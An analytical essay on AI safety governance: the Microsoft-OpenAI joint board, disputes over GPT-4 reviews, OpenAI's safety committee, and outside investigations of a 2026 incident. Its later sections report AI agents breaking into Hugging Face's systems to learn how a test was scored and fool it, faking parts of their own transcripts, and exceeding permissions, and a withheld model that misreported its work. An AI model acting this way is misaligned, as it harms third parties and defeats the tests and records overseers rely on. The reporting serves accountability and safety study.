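The 2023 statement names GPT-4 as one of several models that went through the joint process. Microsoft wrote it about a year after testing GPT-4 on users in India, reportedly without the board's clearance. The statement's account of the board doesn't mention that test, so a British official reading it would have had no reason to suspect that anyone had bypassed the board. The statement may still be accurate, since the board could have reviewed GPT-4 between the test and the public release in March 2023.

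### Votes and recusal on a two-company board

Microsoft's description doesn't name the board's members or give a number of seats, a voting threshold or a recusal rule. It also doesn't explain what happens when the two companies disagree. An outsider relying on it alone can't tell whether the board's approval of a model means that anyone other than the developer was persuaded.

Suppose each company has three of six seats and a motion needs four votes, so every motion needs at least one vote from each company. If a model can't go out until the board approves it, either company can block the release. If a model goes out unless the board stops it, either company can block the stop. The same seats and majority therefore favour the more cautious company in the first case and the less cautious one in the second.

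Recusal would be hard to apply on this board. OpenAI's members have an obvious conflict when the board reviews an OpenAI model. If they withdraw, Microsoft's members decide alone, and Microsoft wants to sell the same model. If Microsoft's members also withdraw, nobody is left unless the board has outside members, though its name doesn't suggest that it does. Even one company's withdrawal would leave the board unable to act if four votes were still required.

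A board like this can still be a useful check when the companies want different things. Microsoft may want a model in its search engine this autumn, while OpenAI might worry that a bad first impression will damage the model's reputation. Each then has a reason to read the other's papers closely. When both want the launch, either company's veto protects the public much less.

Outsiders also need to know the rules to judge whether a company broke them. A live test in a search engine looks like a "downstream deployment" on a plain reading, but the companies may have agreed on an exception for small trials. Three disputes about the board depend partly on such details. They involve different people and different alleged wrongs, but are easy to confuse because they all involve GPT-4 and reflect badly on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

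### Microsoft's test in India

The first dispute concerns Microsoft's reported test of GPT-4 through Bing in India in 2022. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises an investigation in The New Yorker by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. By this account, Microsoft ran the test without users' knowledge, against OpenAI's advice and without clearance from the joint board.

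Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, told Chambers of Technology Record that Microsoft received a new model from OpenAI in the summer of 2022 and immediately had a group of testers probe it. If that model was GPT-4, the Indian test probably took place in the second half of the year. Crampton also said the early testing helped OpenAI make the model safer, so users in India may have had a version with fewer safeguards than the one released the following March.

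Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw at first told The New York Times that the Indian tests did not involve GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they did. The confirmation is good evidence because it contradicted the company's earlier denial and brought it no obvious benefit. As Madhyamam reports it, though, Microsoft confirmed only that the test took place, not that it needed clearance or lacked it.

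Shaw may have believed his denial, since a press officer at a company as large as Microsoft won't know about every trial in its search engine. But the denial was specific enough to check, and it turned out to be wrong, so Microsoft's next denial about its own testing deserves somewhat less weight.

It is harder to say what OpenAI's leaders did wrong. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, lists this omission among the reasons the directors came to distrust him.

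But Madhyamam also reports that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time. If Altman didn't know, he had nothing to pass on. Both accounts can be true if he learned of the test after it began but before the meeting. Somebody at OpenAI must have known of the plan to advise against it. When Altman found out matters to the complaint against him but not to the complaint against Microsoft.

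Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, described the incident as "kind of completely ignored". That remark comes from the magazine's investigation, not from testimony. Hilton has also taken a position in the wider dispute, as one of 12 former OpenAI employees who joined a court filing in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company (Fortune, 2025).

Markov, another of the 12 people who joined the filing, told Fortune that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won, because much of his savings was in OpenAI shares. Hilton may be in the same position. If he is, his criticism runs against his financial interest and deserves more weight.

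Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* provides weak corroboration. It covers a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about adding an unreleased version of GPT-4 to Bing. The report makes it more believable that OpenAI also objected to the Indian test, but the warning concerned the Bing chatbot in general and doesn't show that anyone bypassed the joint board.

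### The three GPT-4 features

The second dispute is about what Altman told OpenAI's directors. OpenAI was a nonprofit with a commercial subsidiary, and the nonprofit's directors could dismiss him, as they did in November 2023. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, he told them in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the safety board had approved only one.

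The allegation is that Altman misreported the joint board's decisions to the people who supervised him. Microsoft isn't accused of anything here, and the allegation could be true even if nobody released the other two features without approval. McCauley later testified that OpenAI's structure was meant to resist pressure from investors. Piedmont Exedra reports her testimony that this structure needed the company's leaders to keep the directors informed. Even a fair vote on the joint board would have been little use to the directors if they were then told the wrong result.

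Such a count can be wrong for innocent reasons. Altman might have confused features awaiting approval with approved ones, or repeated what a staff member had told him. The board might also have approved two features on conditions that OpenAI hadn't yet met.

The direction of the error gives a little more evidence about whether it was careless, since a careless executive should sometimes report fewer approvals than there were. The claim about GPT-4 Turbo, if it was false, was a second error in favour of release. If careless errors were equally likely in either direction, two would both favour release one time in four. But directors are much more likely to remember and complain about errors that worried them, so the errors that became public aren't a fair sample.

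The details about the three features come from insider accounts in Hagey's book that were not given under oath. Toner and McCauley did testify in 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, and both said there had been concerns about Altman's truthfulness (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). McCauley told the court that the directors "had real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that former directors said he was removed for a pattern of behaviour involving his "honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight".

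Both women took part in the decision to dismiss Altman and lost their board seats when he returned (Fortune, 2026), so they have an interest in showing that they were right and a reason to describe his conduct harshly. They have less reason to invent a discrepancy that the joint board's records could disprove.

On the witness stand, Altman defended his honesty in general terms, calling himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive, Altman replied that he had heard people say that. An honest or a dishonest executive would have given these answers, so they are little evidence either way. A record of the other two approvals would have been far more useful to him.

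### The claimed exemption for GPT-4 Turbo

The third dispute is about a supposed exemption from review. On 6 May 2026, the court played a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, reports that Altman had told Murati that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. Murati answered "no" when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth.

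Harrison Dupré doesn't name the model, but is almost certainly describing the release of GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Molo alleged that Altman released it without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one.

Murati's evidence is the strongest in any of the three disputes, because she described, under penalty of perjury, a conversation she took part in. She is a weaker witness on what the lawyers thought. They could confirm or deny giving the advice, and a dated email from one of them would be stronger evidence than either executive's recollection.

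She also has two personal interests in the matter. She now runs Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up valued at $12 billion, which could benefit if customers or researchers leave OpenAI. Eastern Eye reports that she managed the product and safety teams at OpenAI. If a model went out without a required review, she might have been partly responsible, and showing that Altman had misled her would help her.

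On the other hand, Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that Murati wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023 and pressed the directors to justify his removal more fully. Someone motivated only by a grudge would probably have welcomed his dismissal. She feared the company would fall apart without him, so she could want him to stay and still think he had lied to her.

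Altman may have been right that GPT-4 Turbo didn't need a review, even if the lawyers never gave that advice. Microsoft described the trigger as a capability threshold, and an update to a model that the board had already reviewed might not have crossed a new one. But the companies' agreement may have required a review of every new version. Outsiders can't tell which is true without the agreement's text.

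Musk's lawyers asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, what a nonprofit's directors should do about such conduct. He said they could not accept it even if the model turned out to be safe, because AI safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. He thought it equally unacceptable for a chief executive to give the directors unreliable information.

Schizer assumed in his opinion that Molo would prove the facts, so the opinion is not evidence for them. He charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 so far. Randall Jackson, a lawyer for Microsoft, objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology, and Schizer replied that he didn't need to know about it to judge a board's duties. That is a fair answer if the model required a review, but deciding whether it did might well take some knowledge of AI.

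His argument about process is sound, because directors can learn that an unreviewed model was safe only after its release.

### What the trial could settle

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and owns a competitor, xAI, sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that it had abandoned its charitable mission in order to enrich insiders. He also sued Microsoft. His lawyers chose many of the witnesses who criticised Altman, including Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI.

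Campbell testified that OpenAI shifted its focus from research toward products while she was there. She also worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked their predecessors' safety experience. A Rosemary Campbell, presumably the same person, signed the 2025 filing alongside Hilton.

Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the directors "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without communicating with them. Her complaint is separate from the other three because it concerned notice to OpenAI's own directors, not clearance from the joint board. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children.

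Miller (2026) reports in *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* that other witnesses disputed the claim that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments. One was the "chief futurist" at OpenAI, which was a defendant.

No verdict in this case could have settled the three disputes. The question was whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its founding principles and Musk, which a court could answer without deciding whether the Indian test needed clearance or how many features the joint board had approved. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC News. The jury's verdict on liability was only advisory, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Jurors ‘Rose Up to the Plate,’ Judge Seats Nine* explains, and the final decision was hers.

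### Whether the board still operates

It is unclear whether the joint board still meets. In 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and restructured Microsoft's stake. Microsoft still stood to profit from OpenAI's success, so its representatives would have a conflict of interest on any board that reviewed OpenAI's models.

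Microsoft now has its own review process, the Frontier Governance Framework, which appears in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. It covers a model's potential to help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and its ability to do expert work autonomously. Microsoft can deploy models it rates as low or medium risk with suitable safeguards, but those it rates as high or critical need further review first. This process may have replaced the joint board or may run alongside it.

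*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, October 2026) is a letter from three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed. It is addressed to the bodies they consider responsible for safety oversight there: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. The joint board isn't among them, but this is at most weak evidence about its role, since a board shared with Microsoft would be an odd place to complain about a dismissal at OpenAI.

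### Skipping a review and rejecting its result

When a company rejects the board's finding, outsiders can at least compare the board's reasons with the company's objections. They can't do this when the company skips the review, and they may not even know that a review was due.

If the rules required a review, skipping it is a fault, whatever the company's motives and whether or not the model was dangerous. A company might skip the review because it fears the result, or because it considers the model so routine that a review would waste a month.

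Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models have a serious flaw. The board catches 70% of the flawed models it reviews and wrongly holds back 5% of the sound ones. The table shows how the risk depends on which models skip the review.

| Models that skip review (invented figures) | Likelihood ratio for skipping | Flawed share of models that skip | Flawed share of models the board approves |
|---|---|---|---|
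| 20% of sound ones, 10% of flawed ones | 0.5 | 5.3% | 3.8% |
| The same share of each | 1 | 10% | 3.4% |
| 10% of sound ones, 40% of flawed ones | 4 | 31% | 2.3% |

In the middle row, whether a company skips the review is unrelated to whether the model is flawed. An unreviewed model is still about three times as likely to be flawed as one the board approved, because the board hasn't checked it. In the top row, companies mostly skip reviews for sound models, but the unreviewed models are still more dangerous than approved ones. They would be as safe only if the company could sort good models from bad about as well as the board does.

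Outsiders would still put the chance of fault at about 79% after a company refused to concur with a finding of fault from the earlier board, whose findings of fault are right 80% of the time. After a skipped review, they might put it at 10%. A company that expects a bad finding therefore does better to skip the review, provided outsiders react mildly to that. If enough companies worked this out, the bottom row of the table would become the realistic one.

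The companies could make it harder to skip a review by publishing the name of each model the board reviews and the date of its decision. Outsiders would notice a missing entry, and a company with a good reason for skipping a review would have to give it. The list would have exposed the Indian test only if it covered trials as well as full releases.

In the disputes over the three features and GPT-4 Turbo, Altman is instead accused of claiming an approval or an exemption that did not exist. An executive who thinks a model is safe might do that to save time, so a false claim would be weak evidence that the model was dangerous, but much stronger evidence that the directors should check his other reports. They could do so most easily if the joint board sent its decisions to them directly.

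## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI also has a safety body that doesn't include Microsoft, the Safety and Security Committee. Its members are all directors of the nonprofit that controls the company. Outsiders know much more about this committee than about the joint board with Microsoft, because OpenAI has named the committee's members and promised two state attorneys general that the committee will have certain powers. OpenAI has changed the membership repeatedly since 2024, and most of these changes reduced a conflict of interest.

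### Changes in membership

Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, reports that the original members of the committee, created in May 2024, included Altman and the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. The committee could only make recommendations. Its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes, so Altman was helping to assess his own management. Less than ten days before creating the committee, OpenAI had dissolved a long-term safety team. One of the team's leaders, Jan Leike, had left complaining that the company neglected safety in favour of "shiny products".

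Altman left the committee that September, and Paul Nakasone, a retired US general, was among its new members. Fortune's *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* (2024) reports that Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and that the committee could now delay a launch over safety concerns. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, gave the committee this power "along with the full board", so directors outside the committee, including Altman, may still have had a say.

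The attorneys general of California and Delaware prompted the next change when they reviewed OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and received a stake of about 26%, worth $130 billion according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The attorneys general required Kolter to stay off the company's board and gave OpenAI a year to have a second foundation director who was not on it either.

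In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to both its board and the committee. Until 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. If the other members have stayed, the committee now has five members, three of whom are also company directors.

### What the attorneys general require

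The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) makes the committee part of the foundation, not the company. The committee's chair must be a foundation director who doesn't sit on the company's board. The chair may attend all meetings of that board and its committees, and receives the information its members regularly get, plus anything else they get about safety. As chair, Kolter can therefore hear the company's directors discuss a launch, but he can't vote with them and doesn't share their duties to the company.

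Delaware and California describe the second independent seat slightly differently. Delaware requires at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, to be off the company's board within a year, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Christiano's appointment meets that condition. California requires "at least one current" foundation director besides the chair to serve only on the foundation's board. If "current" meant someone already on the board in October 2025, a director appointed later wouldn't count, but it more naturally means someone on the board when the year is up.

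The memorandum is less clear about whether a launch needs the committee's consent or goes ahead unless the committee objects. It promises the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security, which suggests the first. It also confirms that the committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, which suggests the second. If the committee were divided and reached no decision, the launch could be blocked under the first rule but go ahead under the second. The details should be in a contract between the foundation and the company, which OpenAI had to give to the Attorney General but not to the public.

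Under the memorandum, OpenAI must notify California before making any material change to the committee's authority, and a court in San Francisco would settle disputes. These terms give the committee more protection than most internal boards have, since management could normally disband one without telling anyone. But the memorandum doesn't mention a right for California to veto a change.

### From staff to management to the committee

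The *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's April 2025 policy on severe risks, sets out how staff and managers make decisions about a model before it reaches the committee. Staff test the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a team of OpenAI's safety leaders, then decides whether the model has reached the "High" or "Critical" capability threshold. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while a Critical one creates a new kind of risk.

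Staff also describe the planned safeguards in a Safeguards Report, and the group judges whether they are sufficient. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. The group can ask for more tests, or it can recommend release, a more limited release, or stronger safeguards.

When it is unclear whether the policy covers a model, the group decides. The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo was partly about this kind of question. Under this policy, an executive who claims that a doubtful case is exempt should be able to point to the group's decision.

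OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* confirms that the group only advises and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Management can therefore release a model that the group thinks is unsafe. The committee can overrule management by halting the release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds, but it can't use this power to make management release a model. The foundation's board can also remove the company's directors, though that would be a drastic response to a disagreement over one launch.

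The committee can halt a release, but it needs information to judge when to do so. OpenAI said in 2024 that its leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations, so the managers whose decision is under review also present the evidence for it. The Safety Advisory Group might give a more candid account, but its members are also employees. Kolter's access to company meetings helps, as does the company's promise to give the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs.

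OpenAI has also reorganised the staff who assess these risks. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) covers a Financial Times report that the company had broken up its Preparedness team and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the leaders for each area of risk report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Risk assessors who work more closely with the engineers may be better informed, but they could also find it harder to object to a launch.

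The written policy is out of date. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and campaigners critical of the restructuring, OpenAI promised in the policy to update it before having a Critical model, but rated its Astra model Critical for cyber capabilities without doing so. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the policy in August.

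A newer document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its obligations under Californian and EU law. It gives the Safety Advisory Group a vaguer role. The group's recommendations inform the company's written justification for a release "as available and appropriate". Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI faces penalties under California's AI law if it fails to follow this weaker document. OpenAI says it will also keep using the older policy, including where that policy goes beyond the law.

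### Quorum, votes and dissent

The memorandum gives no quorum or voting threshold for the committee and doesn't require it to record or publish dissent. The rules may be in a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024, which Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to release.

If the committee decides by a simple majority of its five members, Kolter and Christiano need one of the three company directors to join them to halt a release. Recusal wouldn't solve this, because if those three withdrew over their seats on the company's board, the remaining two couldn't form a majority of the full committee and might not make a quorum. Replacing members with people from outside the company's board would work better.

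*The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that in November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever used its power, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Not For Private Gain quotes his testimony at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, when he said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

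Kolter's testimony is better evidence than a general assurance because he gave a number under oath that the committee's records could contradict. But he has an interest in showing that his committee works, and two requests for delay are hard to judge without knowing how many models the committee reviewed or how long the delays lasted. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee asks only for delays management will accept.

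### The dispute over shared directors

Critics think the foundation and company boards share too many members for one to supervise the other. When Not For Private Gain published its assessment in September 2026, shortly before Christiano's appointment, Kolter was the only foundation director not also on the company's board. In July the OpenAI Foundation had announced two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, and put them on both boards. The critics add that each runs a business that is a significant OpenAI customer. Such a director might have to vote to halt a product that their own business wants to use.

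The critics also object that the committee's members are part-time and seem to have no staff of their own. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. Calvin later helped produce the 2026 assessment, which found no public evidence that the foundation employed anyone to help oversee the company. He may be biased against OpenAI, which served him with a subpoena at home during the Musk lawsuit, but the company could easily disprove this criticism by naming the staff.

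OpenAI has said little publicly in reply. Route Fifty reported that it didn't respond when CalMatters asked how it would protect the foundation's independence. At the Musk trial, a lawyer asked Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to safety research. Taylor answered that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". The nonprofit can reasonably leave research to the company, but the committee still needs someone who can check it.

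Under OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general, the company's directors may consider only its mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when they decide safety and security matters. They must ignore shareholders' financial interests. A director on both boards therefore has the same duty on each when a safety question arises. Most of the company's directors must also be independent of management, and anyone on both boards must take annual training on their duties.

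This removes the conflict on paper, if everyone agrees on what counts as a safety matter. The rule covers everything the committee does, but a decision to launch a month early could look like ordinary business if nobody refers it to the committee. The company's own board decides which of its directors are independent, and its chief compliance officer helps run the training. The training may not achieve much anyway, since Babcock and colleagues found that warning people about self-serving bias didn't reduce it.

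Directors who serve only on the foundation's board still have some of this conflict, because the foundation owns about a quarter of the company. A delay that lowers the company's value also leaves the foundation with less money for grants. This incentive is much weaker than owning shares would be, because the directors don't receive that money themselves.

### What Christiano's recusal covers

Christiano's appointment came with a recusal that applies only to his other job, as a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates advanced AI models. A footnote to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement says that in this role he "will recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". He can still take part in OpenAI's affairs on its committee, where recusing himself would defeat the purpose of appointing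 him.

The recusal addresses a conflict of interest, since the government adviser could otherwise judge a company whose foundation he helps to run. Because it covers all model evaluations, it also keeps him from assessing OpenAI's competitors, whose unreleased models he might otherwise see. As a result, CAISI loses his help with evaluations, which he had worked on there.

Some of his government work may still affect OpenAI. For example, an industry-wide testing standard would apply to OpenAI, and the footnote doesn't make clear whether that counts as an "OpenAI-related" matter. It is also unclear whether he will stop receiving papers on the subjects he is recused from. If he only stays out of the decisions, his recusal is the weaker kind.

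His government job could also influence him on OpenAI's committee. If his superiors in Washington wanted a model released quickly or held back, he might find it awkward to vote the other way. Outsiders would probably never learn of such pressure.

Christiano's earlier work for OpenAI is probably a smaller problem. In replies to readers of his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he said he owns no OpenAI shares and owned none when he joined the government. He also confirmed that he had signed the company's standard exit agreement, which restricted criticism of OpenAI. One reader saw his long silence about the agreement as a reason to doubt that he would speak out as a director, but found his explanation reasonable.

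Christiano did criticise the company in the statement itself. Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, reported that Christiano thought the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. New directors rarely criticise their own organisation like this, so it is some evidence that he will be independent. But he also had a reason to reassure other safety researchers, some of whom were angry that he had joined. He asked the public to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which the committee's secrecy makes difficult.

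### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says the model was better than its predecessors at finishing demanding tasks without help, but less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might have been unsafe.

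Jain explained the decision in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Both reports attribute the decision to the company, and neither mentions the committee. Management may have dropped the model before the committee had anything to decide, or the committee may have prompted the decision by asking for more data, as Kolter said it had done with other models. So the decision shows that someone at OpenAI was willing to stop a launch, but it isn't evidence that the committee was.

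Outsiders can usually learn more from a company's decision to withhold its own product than from a decision to release it. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models have a serious flaw, and that a company eager to sell them withholds 20% of the flawed ones and 2% of the sound ones. It then withholds 38 models, of which 20, or 53%, are flawed. Of the 962 it releases, 80, or about 8%, are flawed. Withholding a model therefore changes the initial estimate of 10% much more than releasing it does.

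Commercial motives weaken this evidence. If the company also drops a tenth of the remaining models for reasons unrelated to safety, only about 21% of the withheld models are flawed. OpenAI may have had several such reasons. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* notes that OpenAI had released two other GPT-6 models the week before and promised more soon, so skipping one may have done it little harm. It was also under scrutiny after its models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July, and was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Altman had recently endorsed a call to slow down AI development, and cancelling a launch made his endorsement look sincere.

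Customers also dislike a model that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. OpenAI's commercial interest may therefore have favored the same decision as the public's interest in safety. If so, OpenAI sacrificed less by making that decision, though the flaw was just as real.

The timing suggests that OpenAI gave something up by withholding the model. It announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products. It also gave specific reasons, admitting that the new model behaved worse in some ways than the one it was already selling. If OpenAI had only wanted to change its schedule, it could have blamed a technical delay. An outside tester could check this explanation by comparing the two models, but only if OpenAI provided access to the one it withheld.

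## Outside investigators admitted by the developer: the Hugging Face inquiries of 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, and their instructions did not allow them to attack anything outside it.

OpenAI investigated the incident and let three outsiders investigate it too. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. On 26 August OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR and Redwood published a joint report the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning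 and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI reached an agreement with the investigators on 29 July; no regulator appointed them. A day earlier, METR had published its ideas about how such an inquiry should work. According to The Decoder, METR wanted outsiders to trace an agent's misbehaviour back to its training and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. It thought a full inquiry might take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

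OpenAI agreed to a narrower inquiry with seven questions. Six covered which models took part, their instructions, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid anything and whether they worked together. OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, and how well the company had investigated the incident and planned its repairs. It also covered only 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' unauthorised messages in May and their later takeover of some of OpenAI's own systems.

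METR took no payment, which is its standard policy, but it accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models. The investigators used about $400,000 worth in six days.

The investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other information that wasn't already public. It limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although their private report had more than 100, and they paraphrased some of the others. It also removed details of how the main model was trained and used. In return, the investigators could state at the top of their report whether OpenAI had cut anything important that they were unable to describe. They stated that it had not. This is a useful safeguard because readers of a redacted document can't usually tell whether the gaps matter.

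OpenAI sent comments or redactions on four dates between 2 and 24 August, and Wijk and colleagues changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication. They admit that METR relies on good relations with AI companies, and that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. They say this affected some of their judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The admission is probably true, because it weakens their credibility as investigators. Their report may be somewhat gentler than it would have been if OpenAI had no say in whether they were invited again.

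### Testing whether the evidence was complete

The inquiry was meant to last two days. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and part of the message board the agents had improvised to communicate with each other. When the investigators asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and the whole message board, which had 1.2 million entries.

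OpenAI had picked those transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, so it was unclear how much the search had missed. During a second visit, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then ran a larger test, which suggested that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

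OpenAI used a simple search rule, which the investigators could inspect, to collect a much larger set of about 1,300 transcripts, and invited them back for a third visit. When the investigators repeated the test, they could link 99 of 100 messages to an agent in the set. Other investigators could use this method whenever a company selects the evidence, provided they have a second record to sample from.

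The extra visits changed the findings, because the investigators learned only on the third that some agents had faked parts of their own transcripts. OpenAI deserves credit for extending access well beyond the original two days, which the agreement does not seem to have required.

The investigators couldn't question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. Nine OpenAI researchers answered the investigators' questions in some depth, though.

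There was also far too much material for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse it. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues caught it making mistakes and adopting the point of view of the agents it was analysing. They never caught it lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

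### Comparing the findings

The reports came out on the same day, so neither includes a response to the other. Readers have to infer OpenAI's position on each finding from the company's own two documents.

| Question | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI | How they compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agents mainly want? | To learn how the test was scored | To find solutions, though reasoning about the scoring kept them going | Partial agreement |
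| Did agents falsify records? | Yes, in at least 96 transcripts | Not in logs that its graders or monitors see | Apparent contradiction |
| Did they try to deceive people? | Rarely, on weak evidence | Little evidence of it | Agreement |
| Did the test contribute? | Yes, because some tasks were impossible | Yes, for the same reason | Agreement |
| Did training contribute? | Outside the agreed scope | Yes, it rewarded similar behaviour | OpenAI's word alone |
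| Did OpenAI miss warnings? | Outside the agreed scope | Yes, it should have reacted sooner | OpenAI's word alone |

Fortune (2026) reported early on, in July, that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI's technical report similarly says that they "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents were mostly trying to understand the scoring program so that they could fool it.

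The investigators' figures come from 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scoring program and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol then assigned each agent a main motive, which was the scoring program for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely and say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Some agents wanted transcripts partly for clues about the scoring.

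A better argument for their view is that the agents already had the answers. Each task asks for a "flag", a piece of data that proves the agent has succeeded. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags. They kept going because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's summary confirms this and says the mistaken belief caused agents to continue attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the right flag. They could still have been looking for a worked solution to copy, but a search for answers alone doesn't explain the attack.

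The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If agents are only looking for answers, a developer can hide the answers and remove the impossible tasks. It is more worrying if agents will attack another company to learn how to fool an examiner, because developers rely on tests to decide whether a model is safe. OpenAI had some reason to prefer the first explanation, since cheating is a familiar problem that it says affects every leading model. But OpenAI volunteered most of the evidence for the second explanation in its summary, so it doesn't seem to have tried hard to hide it.

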